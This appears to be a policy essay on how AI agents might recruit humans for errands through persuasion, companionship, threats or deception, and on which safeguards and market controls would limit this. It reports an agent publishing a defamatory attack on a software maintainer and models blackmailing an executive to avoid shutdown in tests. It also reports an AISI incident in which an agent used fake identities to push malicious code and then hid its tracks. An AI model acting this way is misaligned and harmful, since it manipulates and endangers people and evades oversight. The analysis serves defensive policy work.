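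An AI could also use persuasion to raise money. At the rate in the experiment, about 140 conversations would raise an extra £30, which might pay for an errand. But an unknown agent would presumably find it harder to raise money than a well-known charity would, and it would need an account or a wallet to spend the money.

### Companionship and belief

Friends and relatives made most of the requests in the mule survey. Most AI agents can't ask for a favour as a friend, but a companion chatbot may be able to.

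The most often cited case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. On 2 December 2021, aged 19, he created a companion called Sarai on the app Replika. On Christmas Day, police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and he told them he was there to kill the Queen. He and the chatbot had exchanged more than 5,000 messages by then, or over 200 a day, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

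Some of the chatbot's replies encouraged Chail. On 22 December, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it told him that would be all right. Two days later, it agreed that they would be united in death. He told a psychiatrist that this was quite a big motivation, so the reply is the clearest example here of a promise about the future. But on 11 December, the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live.

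In the sentencing remarks for *R v Chail*, the judge (Hilliard, 2023) found that Chail had formed the plan earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic and months before he joined Replika. He had bought the crossbow in November. The judge accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas and had the delusion that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot, but did not find that the chatbot had caused the crime. The judge's clearest finding about its influence was that Chail gave up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live.

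The suggestion that the chatbot made things worse comes from the psychiatrists. One thought Chail's loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's expert thought its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Krook therefore goes too far in writing that the judge found the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

Krook argues that a human who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement. In one case, the court said that if a man hears that somebody intends to kill his wife, replying "oh goody" could be enough. But Chail said that Sarai and the other figures he saw had encouraged him without telling him to do it. Chail's case is evidence that an agreeable companion may reinforce a plan that somebody already has, but it doesn't show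 whether a companion could give a plan to somebody who has none.

People have also acted for the benefit of a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. Some protesters described GPT-4o as a friend, while others preferred its writing. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign to keep it. The protests are well documented, but there seems to be no good evidence that GPT-4o organised them.

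Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes something closer to recruitment, based on public posts by users whose chatbots had taken on mystical personas. Some of these users spread texts that the chatbots had written, including prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez compares the personas to parasites that use people to reproduce. The posts show that people spread the texts, but not that the chatbots aimed to make them do so. Some users may have shared the texts for fun. Public posts also can't show what share of users spread such texts.

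### Pressure and threats

Volunteers who maintain free software are a natural target for AI agents, because anyone can offer them useful code and ask them to approve it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting program that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, turned it down because the project requires a human who can show that they understand the code. The agent then published an attack on him, which he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

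The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a post that accused him of insecurity and prejudice and presented invented details as fact. He still didn't accept the code. He called the attack "ineffectual", but thinks it would work today against the right person. The agent later apologised.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The operator described a "social experiment" with very little supervision and shared the agent's personality file, which included the instruction "Don't stand down". Nobody has verified this account. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an AI.

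This was retaliation, not blackmail. A blackmailer would have shown Shambaugh the post privately and offered not to publish it if he approved the code. The agent gave up most of its leverage by publishing first.

Anthropic tested the more calculating version in 2025. In its best-known experiment, a model managing email at a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and according to Shambaugh it called such scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The executive was fictional, so the experiment didn't measure how often people give in to such threats.

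A threat could motivate someone far more than a fee. Someone who would never forge a document for $90 might do it to save a marriage. But a threat based on real secrets requires damaging information about a particular person, so an agent can't send the same one to a hundred strangers. An invented accusation with a fake picture would be easier to produce in bulk. In both cases, the victim has a strong reason to go to the police, which a satisfied volunteer does not.

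### When the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to

The most serious documented attempt at deception happened during the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-security tests of July 2026. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

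It also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected a trick and opened the code in a secure, isolated environment.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told it either to deceive people or not to. AISI isn't certain that the agent knew the people were real. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests, and AISI was still arranging an independent review by the research group METR, so the public account comes largely from AISI.

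In both software cases, the target's job was to check what the agent wanted approved. The maintainer in AISI's case could read the code, so the number of apparent supporters mattered less. A courier cannot inspect the contents of a sealed box, so the two refusals are a poor guide to how often an ordinary tasker would detect a lie.

An agent that can't pay people must give them another reason to help, so its lie will often appeal to a good cause. Instead of hiring people for the three errands, the stalker's agent could post in a neighbourhood group that a frightened dog had run off near a certain address, and ask whether the owner's blue car was parked outside that night. Several neighbours might look out of the window and answer for free.

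### What the existing safeguards reach

Identity checks on payments apply to these inducements only if someone eventually gets paid, so the first column of the table covers only the agent's credential.

| Inducement | Agent credential | Disclosure of the AI | Platform rules | Liability of the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work or information | Helps trace the operator | Reaches it, but useful work is useful from anyone | Code-sharing sites can require human review | Applies if the helper knows or suspects the purpose |
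| Companionship | Adds little if the app's maker is known | Adds little, since most users already know | Depends on the companion app | Applies, but a dependent user may not think clearly about risk |
| Praise and status | Helps trace the operator | May add to the appeal, as it did for Schiavo | Hard to define in a rule | Applies if the helper knows or suspects the purpose |
| Cause or belief | Shows who is behind the appeal | May raise doubts about sincerity | Moderators can check public appeals | Weak against committed believers |
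| Promise about the future | Shows who should keep the promise | Warns that software made the promise | Can ban work before hiring | Applies if the helper knows or suspects the purpose |
| Threat | Helps police find the operator | Doesn't make the threatened harm any smaller | Can remove posts and accounts | May punish the victim |
| Deception about the task | Helps afterwards | Reveals the AI but not the purpose | Can compare related requests | Doesn't reach an innocent helper |

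Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act applies whether or not money changes hands, so an agent asking for a favour must normally say that it is an AI. But the volunteers in the AI Village already knew they were helping an AI, and many volunteered for that reason. Hiring platforms lose most of their advantage as a place to control requests, because an unpaid request may appear in a private chat, a neighbourhood group or a discussion of code, where nobody holds a fee in escrow.

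### Controls on the influence itself

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour, if this is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or somebody else. The ban would probably cover an AI companion that exploited its user's loneliness to get him to follow a stranger home, but it wouldn't cover an honest appeal for Save the Children. Many cases in between would be hard to prove, because an agent that overwhelms somebody with plausible claims can look as if it is just arguing well.

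A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It could require companion apps to ensure that their chatbots never ask users to run errands, contact strangers or spread messages on the chatbot's behalf. A chatbot could still suggest that a user phone their mother, since that is for the user's benefit. Regulators could open test accounts, talk to the chatbot for several weeks and count the requests. The rule wouldn't have stopped the chatbot from reassuring Chail, so it would need to be paired with a rule against encouraging violence.

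Another possible control is to limit message length and speed, which removed the AI's lead over the debaters. However, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test the effect on donations, and a slow, terse assistant would annoy millions of people who had asked it for help. A limit would make more sense for unsolicited messages to strangers, though an agent could still hold a thousand slow conversations at once.

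#### Gaps in the law of extortion

Extortion law covers threats for money better than threats for favours. In England, blackmail requires an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gaining money or other property or causing someone to lose it. A threat to expose an affair unless the victim pays £500 clearly qualifies, but a threat to expose it unless the victim photographs a house may not.

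American federal law has a similar gap. In 2013 the US Supreme Court overturned the extortion conviction of an investment manager accused of threatening to reveal a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended his fund. The Court held that a recommendation isn't property that one person can obtain from another. Some states, including New York, have a separate offence of coercion for forcing someone to act against their will. Legislators elsewhere could copy it, although prosecutors would still have to show that a human intended the threat. An operator who really had left the agent to act on its own might not have intended it.

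A blackmail victim may be in more legal danger than the AI's operator. A person who commits a crime to keep an affair secret can't plead duress in England, because exposure isn't a grave enough threat. That gives them a reason to hide what they did, which leaves them open to further demands. Police could offer confidential reporting and a clear assurance of lenient treatment for anyone who comes forward before doing what the agent wants. Telling people that giving in once rarely ends blackmail would also help.

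#### What developers can see

A company that hosts a model can see the conversation, which a bank or a hiring site cannot. Chail told his companion that he was an assassin on 5 December, twenty days before his arrest. If Replika's maker had reviewed that message, it might have warned the police. But four days later the chatbot suggested romantic role play, and many users of such apps pretend to be assassins without buying a weapon. Reviewing every such message would mean reading many private, harmless conversations.

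Monitoring an agent's actions is less intrusive and may be more accurate. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it is now adding some. An alert for any agent that opens several accounts in different names would have been a good first step.

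Developers can easily miss a campaign run by an AI agent. The operator of MJ Rathbun switched the agent between models from several companies, so no single company had the full picture, as Shambaugh reports. If the operator had used only open models on a private computer, no developer would have seen anything. Code-sharing sites and social networks may be better placed to notice a campaign, because the sites where the agent contacts people would still see its messages.

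### What money still buys

Unpaid help was slow and unreliable even when the task was pleasant. In the first AI Village event, the agents sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days, and the one venue that negotiated wanted $7,500, which persuasion could not have replaced. Some of the delay came from the agents' incompetence, such as the four days they spent looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up. Better models would waste less time but would still have to wait for volunteers.

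A year later, stronger models had a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's time as an organiser. AI Digest's *Organise an event!*, another AI-written summary, reports that 15 people came, although more than 70 had said they would. The first event had attracted 23 people with no budget. Novelty may explain part of the difference, and an agent can't rely on it for long. Someone who promised a favour also loses little by staying at home, whereas a tasker who doesn't turn up loses the fee.

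Skilled or risky work should be even harder to get without pay. Schiavo offered to buy a cake and supplies for a follow-up event, but reserved the right to refuse strange requests. The North Korean schemes paid people to keep laptops running at home for months. There seems to be no published case of an AI agent persuading a stranger to commit a serious crime without pay, threats or deception. People committed to a cause may be an exception, since some have committed serious crimes for one without any help from AI.

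An agent can make up for a low acceptance rate by asking more people, but more people may then report it. Suppose 2 per cent of people would do a certain errand for money and only 0.1 per cent would do it as a favour. To have an 87 per cent chance of finding a helper, the agent would have to ask about 100 people if it could pay and about 2,000 if it could not. Now suppose 1 per cent of those who refuse report the request, and the first report stops the agent. Its chance of finding a helper before that happens is about 64 per cent with money and about 9 per cent without. These rates are invented, but the comparison suggests that payment checks and easy reporting would work better together than either would alone.

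The protection is weakest for favours so small that nobody thinks to refuse or report them. A stranger offered to make a phone call for the AI Village, and looking out of a window to check for a blue car takes less effort than that. The stalker's agent needs only a few such favours to learn where somebody goes every day.

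## Is it enough to make hiring people dearer and slower?

An agent that needs only a small favour or has a willing nominee can get past most of these controls. Supporters can still make the more modest claim that a control doesn't have to stop every hire if it makes hiring more expensive, slower and easier to detect. A scheme that costs more than it brings in will stop even if nobody catches the organiser.

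The best evidence comes from older markets in which spammers and fraudsters pay people online to get past checks designed to stop software. They have done this for about twenty years, and several research teams have tracked what it cost.

### What happened to prices

For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought puzzle solutions from eight services and also signed up as workers. In 2007, employers paid as much as $10 for 1,000 solved puzzles. By 2010 a common wage was 75 cents per 1,000, because employers had turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The security company F5 later tried the work at 2Captcha, the service that ARC's testers had wanted GPT-4 to join, and earned about 40 cents per 1,000.

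A harder puzzle that Microsoft introduced on its Club Bing site in December 2009 helped only for a while. It asked people to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Five weeks later, a service called DeCaptcher was selling solutions at double its usual price. Its workers took more than twice as long as usual and got fewer than half of the puzzles right, but customers could buy more attempts.

Requiring phone verification made accounts much more expensive for abusers, but many accepted the cost as a business expense. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) studied Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for freelance work. They judged 29.2 per cent of a random sample of 2,000 jobs to be abusive, although about a third of those were for articles meant to push websites up search results. Some of the other abusive jobs asked for accounts on Craigslist, a classified adverts site that began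 to require phone verification in 2008. The price of a verified account stayed high for at least two years, yet demand for people to post adverts on Craigslist kept growing, and the price offered per advert nearly quadrupled within a year.

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts. Such accounts typically cost $40 per 1,000, according to the RCMP, Canada's federal police. Twitter then shut down 95 per cent of the accounts these sellers had created, The Daily Dot reports. When the researchers ordered more accounts, Twitter suspended most of the new ones immediately. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Put a Dent in the Twitter Underground*, some sellers stopped trading for a time, but the market soon began to recover.

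*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a later study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, shows how a good check can weaken. Phone-verified Google accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as ordinary ones. Then sellers found free internet phone numbers, and the price of the cheaper verified accounts fell by about a third. Google blocked some of these numbers and limited how often others could be used. The price recovered, but by April the sellers had largely moved to other phone companies.

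| Market and change | Before | After | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA solving: new puzzle, December 2009 | $2 per 1,000 | $4 per 1,000, once solutions were on sale | Workers solved 46.5% correctly |
| Craigslist accounts: phone check, spring 2008 | No price reported | $4 each by the end of 2008 | About $2, a spike above $5 in October 2009, then $2 to $3 |
| Twitter accounts: mass suspension, 2013 | About $40 per 1,000 | 90% of new purchases suspended at once | 54% suspended at once two weeks later |
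| Google accounts: limits on abused phone companies, January 2014 | Cheaper accounts down 30–40% | Back to the earlier price | One phone company's share of purchased accounts fell from 80% to 12% |

In these markets, a check could keep prices up for months or years, but only if somebody maintained it. Thomas and colleagues recommend watching black-market prices to catch a failing check early. Hiring platforms and banks could likewise watch the price of rented accounts. One RentAHuman client offered $150 for a verified financial account. If the market price fell to $15, identity checks would probably be getting easier to beat.

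Closing a whole marketplace has a less encouraging record. US authorities shut down Silk Road, an anonymous market best known for drugs, in 2013. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) studied the markets that followed. Reason's *After Silk Road, Online Illicit Marketplaces for Drugs and Weapons Grow* quotes its conclusion that the takedown "spawned an entire, dynamic, online anonymous marketplace ecosystem". The markets it tracked took in nearly half a million dollars a day on average, Security Affairs reports. This average doesn't show how quickly trade recovered, or how much larger it might have become if Silk Road had stayed open. But *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* cites several studies that also found that police operations moved buyers and sellers to other markets without limiting their activity.

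Closing RentAHuman would probably disrupt agents' hiring more than the Silk Road takedown disrupted drug sales, because RentAHuman's competitors had almost no jobs in 2026. The disruption would be smaller if those competitors grew.

### What an extra $180 would stop

The participation condition can express a higher risk of punishment as a price. Suppose a tasker regards punishment as equivalent to losing $20,000, and new controls raise the chance of it from 0.1 to 1 per cent per job. The expected penalty rises from $20 to $200, so the tasker would want $180 more to accept the job. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation applies only if the tasker knows the risk has increased.

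The table adds $180 for each person who knows or suspects that the job is criminal. It uses prices from the RentAHuman adverts and the invented parcel fraud.

| Job | Labour cost before | Labour cost after | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people each open an email account | $1,200 | $19,200 | Stops it, since bulk sellers have charged under a dollar per account |
| Kim, Sam and Ines move one stolen phone | $70 | $430 | Leaves a profit of $70 if the phone resells for $500 |
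| One person opens a financial account and hands it over | $150 | $330 | Survives if the account lasts, at $11 an errand over 30 errands |
| One person impersonates an engineer for 30 hours | $1,800 | $1,980 | Barely changes it |

The extra cost stops jobs in which each person's contribution is worth little. It does much less to stop jobs in which one person's help is worth thousands of dollars, and a principal who wants revenge may not consider the cost at all.

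Ines suspects nothing, so her pay doesn't change. If the fraudster could also deceive Kim and Sam, the labour cost would go back to $70.

A fee or delay on every job causes a different problem, because it also deters legitimate customers. Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* points out that making puzzle-solving more expensive would deter some abuse but also prevent some legitimate outsourcing, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger. Similarly, if a platform held every job for two days, a shopkeeper might give up on a $40 errand, while a stalker might be willing to wait.

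### When one nominee defeats three controls

Suppose an agent faces four controls: a bank's identity check, a register of agents, a platform's check on its clients, and a moderator who reads the job. Each stops 80 per cent of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 0.16 per cent. That would be excellent protection from four mediocre controls.

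But the first three all depend on the identity of the person who presents themselves. A nominee who opens the bank account can also register the agent and sign up as the client. Suppose half of all attempts have a willing nominee who defeats all three. Only the moderator stands in their way, so the share that gets through is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0016 = 0.1008

or about 10 per cent, some 63 times as much. These percentages are also illustrations. Nobody has measured how often real controls on agents fail together.

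Making the three identity checks stricter would hardly help in this example. If each stopped 95 per cent of the attempts without a nominee, about 10 per cent of all attempts would still get through. Halving either the moderator's error rate or the share of attempts that have a nominee would cut the total to about 5 per cent. A platform with money for one improvement should probably spend it on removing adverts for rented accounts or on reading jobs more carefully, rather than on a fourth identity check.

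Repeated attempts widen the gap. After ten attempts, an agent with a nominee would have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one job past the moderator, while an agent without one would have a 1.6 per cent chance of getting a job past all four controls. The half-and-half split wouldn't last, because people whose attempts failed would have a reason to find nominees.

The Google study contains the closest real example. Phone verification was supposed to add a second, more expensive obstacle after the CAPTCHA. But sellers could get some internet phone numbers by solving another CAPTCHA, so they could pass both checks by solving CAPTCHAs. The numbers were also reusable, so solving one CAPTCHA for a number could lead to 25 verified accounts. Thomas and colleagues also found that the abusive numbers from ordinary phone companies came from the same places as the CAPTCHA workers, so cheap labour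 was weakening both checks.

### Choosing the country

Differences between countries can make several controls fail together. An agent, or whoever runs it, can choose where its wallet company is based, which platform it uses and where its taskers live. Suppose 19 countries out of 20 stop 80 per cent of harmful attempts and the other stops none. The average is 76 per cent, but an agent that can work from anywhere will face no control if it finds the twentieth country. If that country is lax about wallets, platforms and taskers, the agent can avoid all three controls by using it for everything.

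The older labour markets were already international. When Motoyama and colleagues sent the CAPTCHA services a puzzle asking workers to type the current time, 78 per cent of the usable answers matched the time zone that includes China. On Freelancer.com, 41 per cent of the clients posting abusive jobs said they were in the United States, and 39 per cent of the bidders said they were in India. If a client in the United States hired a worker in India, American police would need help from abroad to question the worker, and Indian police might see little reason to pursue a job that paid a few dollars and harmed a company overseas.

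Most jobs on RentAHuman could also move. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 91.7 per cent of the listings in their sample allowed remote work. Among the criminal jobs, opening accounts and attending video interviews are easy to move, but collecting a package is not.

| Choice | What the agent can avoid | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Strict identity checks or rules on transfers | The tasker needs money they can spend locally |
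| Platform | Checks on clients, labels and screening | The platform needs workers who can do the job |
| Tasker | Strict criminal liability, or police likely to investigate | A physical errand needs somebody nearby |

Liability is therefore the hardest of these controls to avoid when a physical errand has to be done in a particular place. A fraudster who wants parcels forwarded could avoid the English offence based on suspicion by hiring people in Chicago instead of Manchester. But someone who wants a warehouse in Manchester watched has to use a person who can get there, and English law will apply to that person wherever the agent, the wallet and the platform are.

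Governments can also apply their rules to foreign companies that serve their residents. The EU AI Act, for example, covers providers outside the EU that offer AI systems there. A large company that wants European customers has good reason to comply. A small platform with no staff or money in Europe has less reason to, so governments may have more success pressuring the banks and exchanges it needs.

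### Many helpers or one

Each extra hire costs money and adds another chance of discovery. If every hire has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a scheme, a scheme that needs 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of discovery, while one that needs a single person has only a 1 per cent chance. Delay also makes discovery more likely. If investigators have a 2 per cent chance of noticing a scheme on any given day, stretching it from five days to fifty raises the chance of discovery from about 10 to about 64 per cent. Stretching a one-day errand to three days raises it only from 2 to about 6 per cent.

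The evidence from the earlier markets is mostly about schemes that need many hires. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a spammer who paid a tenth of a cent for a solved puzzle had to send about 100 messages from the new email account to break even. An email provider could therefore make spamming unprofitable by closing accounts before the hundredth message, even if it couldn't keep spammers from opening them. The exact number isn't reliable, because the estimate relied on one study of a different kind of spam, but the reasoning also applies to an agent that wants hundreds of fake accounts or money mules.

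The case for making hiring more expensive and slower doesn't apply to a scheme whose whole value comes from one act. The men who recruited two women for the killing at Kuala Lumpur's airport had them practise on strangers first, so hiring them a few days later would probably have changed nothing.

Google limited the burden on honest users by requiring a text-message check only after a warning sign, such as several sign-ups from one internet address. A hiring platform could likewise require stronger proof of identity only after a client's tenth hire. That would spare most shopkeepers and hinder large schemes, but a scheme that needs only one helper would go almost unchecked. The platform would also need a trigger based on the job itself, so that a request to open a financial account or put a substance on a stranger gets a full review even if it is the client's first.
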